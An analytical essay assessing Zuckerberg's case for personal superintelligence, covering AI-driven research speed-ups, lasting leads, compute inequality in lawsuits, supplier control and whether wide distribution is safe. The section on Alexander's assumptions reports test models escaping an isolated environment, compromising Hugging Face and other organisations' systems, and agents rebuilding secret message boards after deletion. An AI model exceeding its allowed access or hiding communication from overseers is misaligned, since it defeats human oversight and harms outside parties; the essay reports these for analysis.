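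Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the overall pace of AI progress requires much more than doubling researchers' work. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. AI improves through more training compute and through better methods. If each used to contribute half of the progress and only methods speed up, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra's simple model gives the two equal weight, so tripling the pace at which methods improve, with the same computing power, takes nine times as much work.

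She estimates the boost at four to nine times, then raises it to about ten because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own gain at about twelve times, though METR considered this very weak evidence. If better AI then speeds up the researchers further, a naive extrapolation would put superintelligence less than a year away.

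Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is more sceptical. He points out that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the frontier, and cites a finding by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute as an explanation, so both findings could be partly right. Naam also calculates that, on tasks inside AI companies, AI is 80% reliable only on work that takes a human up to about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's benchmark gives figures 41 and 33 times as long.

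AI is also getting better at real work, though unevenly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI says that humans remain central. Forecasters have also underestimated the pace. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up this year of only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

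A speed-up that every developer shares makes a lead of a given length more valuable but doesn't lengthen it. The lead grows if the leader speeds up first. Suppose the leader starts three months ahead and improves twice as fast as its rival for a year. It is then 15 months ahead at the rival's pace. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, its advantage has grown from 1.8 times to about 18 times. If the rival achieves the same speed-up after six months, the gap stops growing at nine months of progress at the old pace, an advantage of about six times.

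### One per cent of the world's computing power

In the Meta essay, Zuckerberg imagines an AI that improves itself until it gets 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt. A laboratory that has this AI and a share s of the world's computing power would match everyone else combined when

100 × s = 1 − s

which gives s = 1/101, or just under 1%. With 10% of the world's computing power, it would have 11 times as much effective computing power as everyone else. But this assumes that the others learn nothing. If their AI became 50 times as efficient, the laboratory would need a third of the world's computing power to match them, and if they caught up completely, it would need half.

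At recent rates, a few months' lead would produce far less than a hundredfold gap. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite estimates that better algorithms make training about three times as efficient each year, and that improvements made after the initial training add another factor of three. At the combined rate of nine times a year, a hundredfold gain takes about two years. For a three-month lead to produce that gain, efficiency would have to double about every two weeks. The comparison is rough, because the estimates concern the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, while Zuckerberg has in mind the output of each gigawatt.

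Zuckerberg thinks any laboratory that doesn't use its computing power for self-improvement will fall behind. He considers that several laboratories might reach self-improvement at about the same time and their AIs might check one another, but he doubts that anyone can rely on those AIs to be benevolent. He therefore wants Meta, other laboratories and cloud companies to build enough computing power to stay competitive in self-improvement while devoting the "significant majority" of it to people's own goals.

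A majority of the hardware might not be enough. Suppose people direct 90% of the computing power and self-improving AI uses the other 10%. If only that 10% becomes 100 times as efficient, it supplies 92% of the effective computing power. Zuckerberg's plan therefore requires laboratories to pass each improvement on to the public's AI quickly. With a three-month delay, the self-improving AI would have 17% of the effective total if efficiency doubled every 3.6 months, 47% if it doubled every month and 88% if it doubled every half-month. The plan works at roughly today's pace of improvement but fails for the very fast self-improvement he fears, unless the laboratories share their gains almost immediately or rivals divide the self-improving AI between them.

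### Assets that outlast the lead

A leader doesn't need to stay ahead if it can use its lead to gain a lasting advantage. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a country or company could buy up rare minerals or the best sites for power generation before others saw their value. It could also build solar farms on the high seas or in space, where the law is unclear, file patents on an unprecedented scale, or use its temporary influence to shape regulation.

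Patents can turn a very short lead into a long one. In most countries, the first person to file for an invention can get the exclusive right to it for 20 years, even if a rival would have thought of it a month later. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers on the telephone on the same day. American law then had different rules for who got a patent, but the patent gave a similar exclusive right. Bell got it, and his company used it and a later one to keep competitors out until the patents expired in 1893 and 1894. A firm with the only superintelligence could file for thousands of inventions that its rivals were about to make.

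MacAskill and Moorhouse use Russia's expansion as a historical example. Russia expanded its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better military technology. Its neighbours later acquired modern weapons too, but Russia still has most of the land. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the same could happen on a larger scale in space, since the Earth intercepts only about two-billionths of the Sun's output. A company could take most of the accessible resources in space without attacking anyone or making anyone poorer in absolute terms.

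Robots could turn an early start into a lasting lead in capital. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a humanoid robot costing $100,000 and bringing in $250,000 a year would pay for itself in less than six months. An owner who reinvested everything could therefore double the number of robots about twice a year. A company that began six months before its rivals would have twice as many robots for as long as this growth continued, even if the rivals' robots were just as good.

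*Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025) describes an extreme case in which one company or country becomes richer than the rest of the world combined. No company today earns even 1% of world output. If one reached 1% and then doubled its income every year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, its income would equal everyone else's combined after about seven years and make up 99% of the total after about 14. An advantage lasting a few months would not be enough. The company would also have to trade with others, which would help them grow. Hadshar accepts that many complications make this outcome less likely, but still considers it possible.

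Governments can also slow the followers down. Zuckerberg says that American export controls on chips have slowed foreign laboratories. A costly domestic licensing rule could also slow the rivals of a company that already had its licence. A party that won office because it was briefly better at persuasion could make such rules itself.

Most of these assets last only while other people respect the owner's claim. A legislature can shorten patents, tax robots or repeal the licensing rule, so the assets are safest for an owner who also influences the legislature. Physical possession is harder to reverse, especially where no law applies. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if international law clearly banned exclusive grabs in space, other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could.

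### Whether domination requires a sudden leap

The decisive strategic advantage that Bostrom described in *Superintelligence* (2014) means complete world domination. Zuckerberg's argument doesn't depend on an advantage that large, since a firm could unfairly dominate one country's courts or one market without ruling the world. But whoever held a decisive advantage could forcibly stop anyone else from catching up, which would be enough to make his premise about lasting power true.

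Bostrom thought that whether one project could pull far ahead depended largely on how long AI took to go from roughly human level to superintelligence, compared with the time separating the leading projects. If the change took days or weeks, the leader would probably complete it before the next project started it. If it took decades, several projects would probably develop side by side. A change lasting months or a few years could lead to either outcome.

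The economist Robin Hanson doubted that one project could leap ahead of the world. In a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, he argued that progress comes mostly from many small innovations across the economy, which others can buy or copy. Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback, argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that before anyone builds AI with an overwhelming impact, somebody will build slightly worse AI with a slightly smaller impact. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Rivals would then have some warning and powerful AI of their own.

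Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that gradual progress could also produce such an advantage, if it was fast enough for a short lead in time to mean a large lead in technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. At ten times the old pace, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of ordinary progress, and a lead of that size seldom decides a war. At a hundred times, it would equal 25 years, roughly the difference between the biplanes of 1915 and the fighters of 1940. Kokotajlo is right that gradual progress doesn't rule out domination, but it would have to be much faster than anything METR has measured.

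Christiano and Kokotajlo both sound more alarmed now. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Kokotajlo expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board, sees "a reasonable chance" that, within six months, a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. The article calls the prediction of an overthrow that soon an outlier, even among people who worry about AI.

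A country that wanted to dominate other countries would face further obstacles. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage only if it improved the state's forces extremely rapidly and could defeat nuclear deterrence. If the improvement were gradual, other states would build their own systems and keep up. If they saw a decisive advantage coming, they could threaten the project, hack it or bomb its data centres. A rival company or an ordinary citizen has no comparable deterrent, so a lead too small to subdue China could still be enough to dominate people at home.

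### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945, when it tested the first one, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. Bostrom thought the United States might have had a decisive advantage, or might have been able to get one by building a large arsenal and threatening to destroy any Soviet nuclear programme. Instead, in 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international agency would control atomic energy and the United States would eventually give up its bombs. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and the American monopoly didn't stop it from taking control of Eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin.

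The American advantage was smaller than it looked. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that the United States had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and 50 in mid-1948, and kept none of them assembled. The Soviet army could have answered an attack by overrunning much of Western Europe. American leaders also thought they had more time than they did. In July 1949 the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Using the monopoly would have meant killing huge numbers of civilians over a threat that seemed years away.

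The lead also encouraged the Soviet Union to catch up. After Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb an urgent priority. Spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs supplied the American design, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it.

A lead in superintelligence would be easier to extend than a lead in atomic bombs, partly because AI already helps to improve AI, while a bomb couldn't help design a better one. The owner would also have less reason to hold back. Unlike the bomb, which was useful only for destruction and threats, superintelligence could bring its owner wealth and influence in peacetime without threatening anyone. But AI may be easier to steal. The Soviet Union needed years to produce the plutonium for a bomb even with the American design, but a spy who copied a model's parameters would have the finished product and need only enough chips to run it.

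The American nuclear monopoly ended in 1949, but a group of early leaders made their position last. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises as nuclear-weapon states only countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualified, and they are still the only ones with that status. Some were bitter enemies and checked one another for decades, but all five had an interest in keeping others out. Several well-matched AI laboratories could likewise check one another while keeping newcomers out.

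## Whether access for everyone makes people equal

Equal access to superintelligence may not make people evenly matched. Two people can get very different results from the same model, and a third party may control what it does for both of them. Zuckerberg's proposal to remedy a dangerous lead by giving everyone superintelligence assumes that equal access is enough to make people evenly matched.

### Who gets access

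Even if billions of people could use a superintelligence for free, many others would still have no access. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated that 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025. Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano and Brendan Luyt, writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, point out that electricity, internet connections and digital skills vary widely across Southeast Asia. A model may also work less well for people whose languages and customs hardly appear in its training data.

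Zuckerberg doesn't want everyone to have the same amount of AI. In the Meta essay, he says the police and the military will have more computing power than the people they guard against, which will let them get "significantly more intelligence from the same models". He says they will sometimes have better models too. He means this as protection against criminals and terrorists, but the state is also a party to every criminal trial, and a prosecutor with the same privileges would have better legal help from AI than the defendant.

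People who have access also use it very unevenly. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied Codex, an OpenAI tool that carries out long tasks for users. Nearly everyone at OpenAI used it. Adoption elsewhere was lower and more uneven, although the number of users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. In a given week, only a little over a tenth of users ran three or more agents at the same time. The researchers were OpenAI employees or paid contractors.

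### What extra computing power buys

A model can use more inference compute by reasoning for longer, or by making many attempts and keeping the best. Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), in *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, made a small model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Its score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 50% to 57%.

In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four AI agents much larger budgets, up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) for each of 14 open-ended problems, such as making a piece of code run faster. All four kept finding better solutions as they used more tokens, but the gain from each tenfold increase peaked early and then shrank.

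They compared the agents with a simple benchmark. Suppose two parties use the same model, one makes n independent attempts at a problem, the other makes m, and each submits its best. Any of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best of all, so the first party wins with probability

n / (n + m)

In this benchmark, a side with ten times its opponent's budget wins ten times out of 11, and a side with 10,000 times the budget almost never loses. As the agents used more tokens, their solutions at first improved faster than the benchmark, and later more slowly.

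Lawsuits differ from these problems because nobody can score a legal brief precisely. A program scored every solution to the problems exactly, so an agent could tell which of its attempts was best, and even the tiniest improvement counted as a win. A judge may not notice that one brief is slightly better than another.

The benefit of a bigger budget also varies by task. According to *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), AI agents with bigger budgets did better on a hacking test, but the most expensive runs were not always the best on a test of defending against hackers. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) found that using more computing power at every step of a web task gave inconsistent results.

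Some of the benefit of a computing budget comes from knowing how to spend it. On one packing puzzle, Liu and colleagues split 100 million tokens among three separate sessions instead of using one long session, and measured a gain equivalent to beating the single session about 82% of the time. In a programming contest, the best human entrants overtook the agents within days because they kept learning about the problem while the agents levelled off. At least with those models, someone with more computing power may still lose to someone who understands the problem better.

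### A free user and an OpenAI researcher

The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day in October 2026, at list prices. OpenAI had put the figure at just over $600 in mid-August. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day in October, so AI use differs almost tenfold even among colleagues at one company.

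If a free user gets 24 cents' worth of AI a day, the median researcher gets 10,000 times as much, or $2,400 worth. No company could afford to close that gap by giving free users more. At list prices, providing a billion people with 24 cents' worth a day would cost about $88 billion a year, and providing each of them with $2,400 worth would cost about seven times the world's annual output. A supplier's own costs are lower than its list prices, but not by enough to change the conclusion.

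Nobody knows how much 10,000 times the computing power would improve a legal case. If it made one side's AI lawyer ten times as skilled, that side would have a 91% chance of winning an otherwise even lawsuit under the contest formula with r = 1. The tenfold figure is an assumption, so the table also shows a smaller and a larger one. Each column assumes that skill rises as a fixed power of the budget. The entries are the richer side's chance of winning an otherwise even case.

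| Richer side's budget, relative to the other's | If 10,000 times the budget gives 3.2 times the skill | If it gives 10 times the skill | If it gives 100 times the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 57% | 64% | 76% |
| 100 times | 64% | 76% | 91% |
| 10,000 times | 76% | 91% | 99% |

Falling AI prices alone don't make these odds more equal. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price of a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. This lets the free user do what only the researcher could do before, but the researcher's money also buys ten times as much, so the ratio between them stays at 10,000.

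Cheaper AI makes people more equal at tasks with a limit on how well they can be done, such as responding to a debt-collection lawsuit. Once a free assistant can fill in the form correctly and send it on time, a better assistant adds nothing to that step. If the case goes to a disputed hearing, how one side's AI compares with the other's matters again.

### What an auction would do

Zuckerberg says that Meta's auction of extra computing power will give everyone the lowest possible price and direct capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable. *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals* (Brandtzaeg, 2026) objects that auctions allocate capacity by purchasing power rather than need. A tenant who is about to lose her home can bid no more than $50 if that is all she has. Her landlord, who stands to lose $1,500 in rent, can easily outbid her, and the auction will record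 his use as more valuable.

An auction does little harm when both sides have the same sum at stake and can afford to fight for it, because they spend equally whatever the price. It does more harm when one side runs out of money. In an even case over $100,000 with r = 1, each side would want to spend $25,000. If one can afford only $1,000, the other does best to spend only $9,000, and it wins 90% of the time instead of 50%.

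That calculation assumes skill rises in proportion to spending. If it rises as slowly as in the middle column of the table, the richer side spends about $6,000 and wins only 61% of the time. So the auction's effect on fairness depends heavily on how quickly extra computing power stops being useful, and nobody has measured this for legal work.

Human lawyers also sell their time to those who can pay, so the auction would extend an existing inequality to AI. Zuckerberg claimed that universal access would remove that inequality.

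### Money, staff and judgement

If two opponents had equally good AI, their other advantages would decide the result. A tenant's AI might tell her to hire a building inspector, get the landlord's repair records and refuse the first settlement offer. She would need money for the inspector, a court order for the records and enough savings to wait for a better offer. The landlord already has the records, and his staff can act on his AI's advice the same day. A company can also give its AI years of data on how similar disputes ended.

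Experiments have had mixed results on whether AI narrows or widens the differences between people. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant. Workers resolved 15% more issues an hour on average. The less experienced and less skilled became both faster and better, while the best became slightly faster and slightly worse. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial with 758 consultants. On tasks that suited the AI, it improved the below-average consultants' work by 43% and the others' by 17%. The trials with law students also suggest that AI narrows the differences.

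Among small businesses in Kenya, by contrast, AI advice widened the gap between strong and weak performers. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues randomly gave 640 entrepreneurs either a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp or an ordinary business guide. The adviser made no difference to performance on average, but owners who had been doing well gained 15–20%, depending on the version of the paper, and those who had been doing badly lost 8–10%. The weaker owners had asked for help with harder problems. In *When GenAI Increases Inequality*, Roldán-Monés (2024) also found that AI widened differences between students in a debating competition, which is closer to a courtroom than customer support is.

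Another paper with a similar finding turned out to be unreliable. It reported that AI nearly doubled the output of the best scientists at a materials company and did little for the weakest. In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the author had been a student, said it had no confidence in the data.

One explanation that fits these results is that AI narrows gaps when people can use its answer as it stands, and widens them when people have to choose what to ask and which advice to follow. A support worker can send the suggested reply, but a shopkeeper who gets five ideas for raising sales has to know which one would work on her street and have the money to try it. Most of these studies used models from 2023 or earlier. Today's agents can choose and carry out more of the steps themselves, so users' judgement may matter less and their budgets more.

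### Who controls the agent

People with equally good AI would still depend on whoever supplies it. Shimabukuro, in an ETC Journal article written with help from an AI, summarises a reply to Zuckerberg by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Goertzel distinguishes the balance of power among a system's users from the balance of power over the system itself. If every personal superintelligence runs on Meta's computers under Meta's licences, he argues, Meta has distributed access but kept the power. He compares this to "home ownership in a company town". Goertzel has long argued for decentralised AI and founded a network that offers it, so he has an interest in this argument too.

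The company could use that power without refusing anyone service. The company decides what the agent will help with, what it costs and when a new version replaces it. Suppose a billion people each let an agent spend $1,000 a year, and the company trains the agents to favour its business partners, redirecting 1% of their spending. Only $10 of each person's annual spending would be redirected, too little to notice, but the partners would gain $10 billion a year in sales.

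Meta has an unusually strong reason to do something like this because it earns nearly all its revenue from advertising. Since December 2025, it has used people's conversations with its AI assistant in most countries to choose which ads to show them. Zuckerberg writes that Meta will align each agent with its user's goals rather than the company's, but he never mentions advertising in his essay.

A supplier's control is a particular problem in court. A human law firm is generally not allowed to represent both sides of a lawsuit, because it could betray one to the other. Two litigants are evenly matched only if their AI lawyers are equally good, and the surest way to achieve that is to give them the same model. One company would then be advising both sides in many lawsuits, including some in which it had an interest. Using separate suppliers would avoid this conflict of interest but could leave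 one side with the weaker model.

An agent also needs permission to act on other companies' systems. In Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026), Mike Masnick supports Zuckerberg's stated goal but calls him the wrong person to pursue it, partly because Facebook sued people who tried to build on its platform. One of them, Power Ventures, ran a service that logged in to Facebook with users' permission and combined their social networks in one place. In 2016 an appeals court ruled that the service had broken the law by continuing after Facebook told it to stop. A personal agent that compares prices or moves someone's photographs to a rival site would need to access companies' systems for its user in much the same way.

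### The Pentagon's objection to Anthropic

The American government has made a complaint similar to Goertzel's. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

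The ruling is weak evidence about how much a supplier can influence a model once a customer is using it, because the judges were deciding whether the government could lawfully treat that influence as a risk. The government may also have had other motives. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

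Still, the Pentagon has its own engineers and lawyers and can buy from another supplier. If it has reason to worry about a supplier's influence, a person with a free account has more reason to. But the case complicates Goertzel's point, because Anthropic wanted to use its influence to protect other people from its customer. An agent that its supplier cannot restrain is better for whoever directs it, but not necessarily for anyone else.

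### Ways to limit the supplier's power

Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot raise the price, change its behaviour or withdraw it. That removes much of the developer's control, though any bias from the original training remains. The user still needs hardware to run the model. Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, cites a report that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle together own more than 70% of the world's computing power for AI. A person who avoids relying on Meta by renting a server from one of these companies relies on that company instead, although moving an open model to another server is easy.

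Competition helps only people who notice a bad deal, so the 1% bias in the shopping example might last for years. Switching to another supplier is also harder when an agent has spent years learning its user's habits, finances and relationships, unless the law requires the old supplier to hand that information to the new one.

Zuckerberg also promises a private mode in which even Meta could not see what people tell their agents, and compares it to WhatsApp's encryption. WhatsApp can carry messages without reading them, but an AI has to process what its user writes. A private mode therefore needs either a model on the user's own device or special chips that hide the data from the company running them. Either could stop Meta from reading a litigant's plans, but neither would stop a biased model from giving biased advice.

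Goodman proposes regulating computing power itself. Owners of data centres would have to serve customers without discrimination and publish who gets their capacity and on what terms. Some would set aside "civic compute credits" for non-profits, local governments and schools, much as American cable companies had to set aside channels for public use. *All Watched Over* (2026) argues that society has to build the distribution of AI's power into how developers make and deploy it, because centralising that power first may never lead to a decentralised future.

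### Compared with today's inequality

Unequal AI could still leave people who now have no help better off. Suppose a company's lawyer is 20 times as effective as a person with no lawyer. With r = 1, that person wins an even case about 5% of the time. If both sides get AI and the company's larger budget makes its AI ten times as good, the person's chance rises to 9%. AI also helps them outside contests, such as by explaining a lease before they sign it.

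Someone who can afford a decent lawyer today might be worse off after the same change. In Unikowsky's example, the weaker of two human lawyers wins 36% of evenly balanced cases. If AI replaced both lawyers and the richer side's AI were ten times as good as the other side's, the poorer side's chance of winning would fall to 9%. Human lawyers have limited working hours and differ in skill by a limited amount, but a rich client can keep buying more computing power.

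Credits for the poorer side would help more than their cost suggests, because the first dollars added to a small budget help the most. In the middle column of the table, raising a litigant's budget from a ten-thousandth of the opponent's to a hundredth raises their chance of winning an even case from 9% to 24%. If the opponent spends $2,400 a day, the litigant's budget would rise from 24 cents a day to $24.

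## Whether wide distribution is safe

Giving everyone superintelligence might make the world more dangerous even if it made lawsuits fairer. The blogger Scott Alexander raised this objection to OpenAI within a week of its launch in December 2015, and critics raised it again when Zuckerberg published his essay.

### The least careful developer

Alexander pictured AI development as a race between Dr. Good, who tests her system until she is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Dr. Good can win only if the best researchers join her and give her a head start, which she loses if she publishes her work. If ten developers have the same published design, and nine would test it for a year but one for only a month, the world gets a barely tested system after a month.

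Alexander also thought people shouldn't ask who would "use" a superintelligence, because the question assumes that somebody could. An AI with badly chosen goals might resist correction, and then it would hardly matter whose computer it ran on. He wrote that sharing AI stops a sole owner from becoming too powerful if AI improves gradually and does what its users want. But he expected AI to leap from animal-level to superhuman ability within weeks, and he warned that if it was also hard to control, sharing it would let the most careless person in the world cause a disaster.

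He worried much less about concentrated power. People had once feared that Microsoft would take over the internet, and then Apple and Google outcompeted it. He expected the government to break up or regulate any company that became too powerful, and he thought rich people having better AI was trivial compared with human extinction.

### Which of his assumptions have held up

Recent events lend the most support to Alexander's doubts about control. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) lists several incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during tests, and Meta reported one involving its own model. According to Platformer, OpenAI's agents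 had coordinated through secret message boards and rebuilt the boards after OpenAI deleted them.

In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Still, when OpenAI lost control of some of its agents, they were looking for answers to a benchmark with some safeguards reduced, and the company regained control. The incident shows that developers can temporarily lose control of an AI, which is far less serious than an AI that nobody can stop.

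AI has improved very quickly, but in steps that rivals matched within months rather than in one sudden leap. That gives developers a chance to find dangerous behaviour in weaker models first, as they did in July.

Alexander was right that competition would make caution harder. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that employees, including senior executives such as Dawn Song, Meta's vice-president of AI research, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development. But the fastest developers mostly kept their models' parameters private, and this did not give Dr. Good the time she needed. Withholding a model slows the race only if its developer is well ahead and chooses to wait.

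His confidence in government is harder to defend. American competition cases take years, and Forethought argues that a head of state could be the one who seizes power. Concentrated control could also lead to a dictatorship that AI made impossible to overthrow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts humanity's permanent loss of influence over its own future as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction, and such a dictatorship would come close to that. To treat it as a lesser harm, Alexander would have to argue that it is much less likely than extinction.

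### Newton's critique and Zuckerberg's answer

In his Platformer column, Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, accuses Zuckerberg of redefining AI safety as a matter of who holds power instead of whether people can control what they build. Newton compares superintelligence to the dragons in the television series *House of the Dragon*. One family keeps a brutal peace while it has all the dragons, but civil war breaks out when the family splits and both sides have them. Newton agrees that concentrated power over AI is terrifying, but notes that nobody in the story suggests giving every person a dragon for safety.

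Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked Chan and Ortutay why Meta thought anyone could control something far smarter than themselves. He wants governments to pause advanced AI development.

Zuckerberg argues in the Meta essay that AI agents would check one another. As many people and businesses as possible would have agents pursuing different goals, and no single system could overpower the rest. He adds that people won't adopt agents that act against them, so once billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, developers will have solved alignment.

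An AI model's popularity is poor evidence that it is aligned. OpenAI had more than a billion weekly users in September 2026, the same month that Pachocki wrote that nobody had solved alignment. A user can see whether an agent books the right flight, but not what it would do with access to a laboratory's servers. The agents might also be too similar to check one another. If a billion agents were split evenly among five models, a fault in one model could affect 200 million of them.

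### When equal rivals restrain each other

Equally equipped rivals restrain each other when each can see an attack coming, survive it and punish the attacker. Lawsuits are designed to work this way. A plaintiff has to notify the defendant of the claim and wait for a reply, a judge decides who wins, and a higher court can reverse the decision.

Hackers attack without warning, and their victims often can't identify them, which makes retaliation difficult. A hacker needs only one flaw to get in, so the defender has to fix them all. If a company has 100 serious flaws and a 99% chance of fixing each one in time, its chance of fixing all of them is 37%. If both sides have equally capable AI, the defender might still have the advantage, because it can search the software first and knows it better, but only if it can fix flaws faster than attackers can use them.

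### How equal AI can favour the attacker

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theory paper on when to release AI models, explains why the same tools may help attackers more than defenders. In the paper, a defender has to build and test a fix, while an attacker only has to make an attack work. AI that speeds up both sides' technical work therefore shortens the attacker's whole job by more.

Suppose an attacker and a defender learn of a flaw on the same day. The attacker needs 30 days to exploit it. The defender needs 10 days to write a fix and 15 to test and install it, so finishes five days ahead. If both get AI that speeds up the attacker's work and the writing of the fix tenfold, but not testing and installation, the attacker finishes in three days and the defender in 16, which leaves the system exposed for 13 days. Giving the defender a 13-day head start with the AI would close the gap.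 AI that also sped up testing and installation tenfold would close it too, because the defender would then finish in two and a half days.

*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a model in which flaws arrive, wait and leave when someone fixes them. Its measure of how many flaws are open at a time stayed at 42% when AI made both attackers and defenders four times as fast, but rose to 81% when only attackers had AI. This supports Zuckerberg's claim that sole control of a hacking superintelligence would make the world less secure, but not his claim that universal access would make systems more secure than they are today.

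### What tests of AI attackers and defenders found

The most direct comparison comes from Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, who gave AI systems matching tasks of exploiting a flaw and repairing it. On 209 publicly known flaws in how programs handle memory, two of the three systems were better at attack:

| AI system | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
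|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |

GPT-5.3-Codex's better record at repair could be due to chance. Heldt and colleagues also used five software environments with unpublished solutions, so that a model was less likely to have seen the answers. Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two of them and lower in three. On a separate set of cryptographic tasks, the systems were better at repair.

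In another experiment, agents running the same model took turns attacking and defending the five environments. The defender changed the code in 117 rounds, and the attacker won 115 of them. This result overstates the defender's weakness, because the attacker could read each fix and the researchers also counted a round as an attacker's win if the fix broke the program. The rounds also came from continuing sessions, so they were not 117 separate trials.

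Defenders did better in other contests. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports 23 contests in which AI defenders patched 54% of the flaws and AI attackers gained initial access through 28%. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the defenders also had to keep the service running and prevent every intrusion, which is closer to what a hospital or bank needs.

### Cybersecurity in 2026

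Outside the laboratory, finding software flaws has become much easier than fixing them. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that the number of flaws disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 in November, more than double the total for 2025. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to install fixes. In one week that month, Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and two American government agencies had outages, which suggested that hurried fixes were breaking systems.

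*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), another mathematical model, suggests that finding vulnerabilities faster may do little for security when repair is the slower step, as it was in 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that operators of critical systems hesitate to use AI tools because there is no standard way to check the tools' quality, a problem that attackers don't have.

The damage so far is smaller than the number of flaws suggests. Joos (2026) reports in *AI finds plenty of security flaws* that attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws traced to AI in the first half of 2026, about the same proportion as for flaws in general. But among the flaws they did use, the median time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack fell from 120 days to 80.

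Zuckerberg cites one case in favour of wide distribution, writing that Hugging Face relied on openly available models to patch its systems after a security incident. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future also thinks that sharing open models helps protect voting and benefits systems. Zuckerberg expects superintelligence to make most of the world's code verifiably secure. If it did, attackers would have far fewer flaws to find, and equal access would favour defenders. But somebody would still have to replace the old software in power stations and hospitals, and attackers could still trick employees into giving them passwords.

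### Why biology is different

A company can restore its files after a cyberattack, but nobody can recall a virus that has started to spread. If other people had equally good AI, they might find a vaccine faster, but victims would die in the meantime. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and no Western country authorised a fully tested vaccine until Britain did in December.

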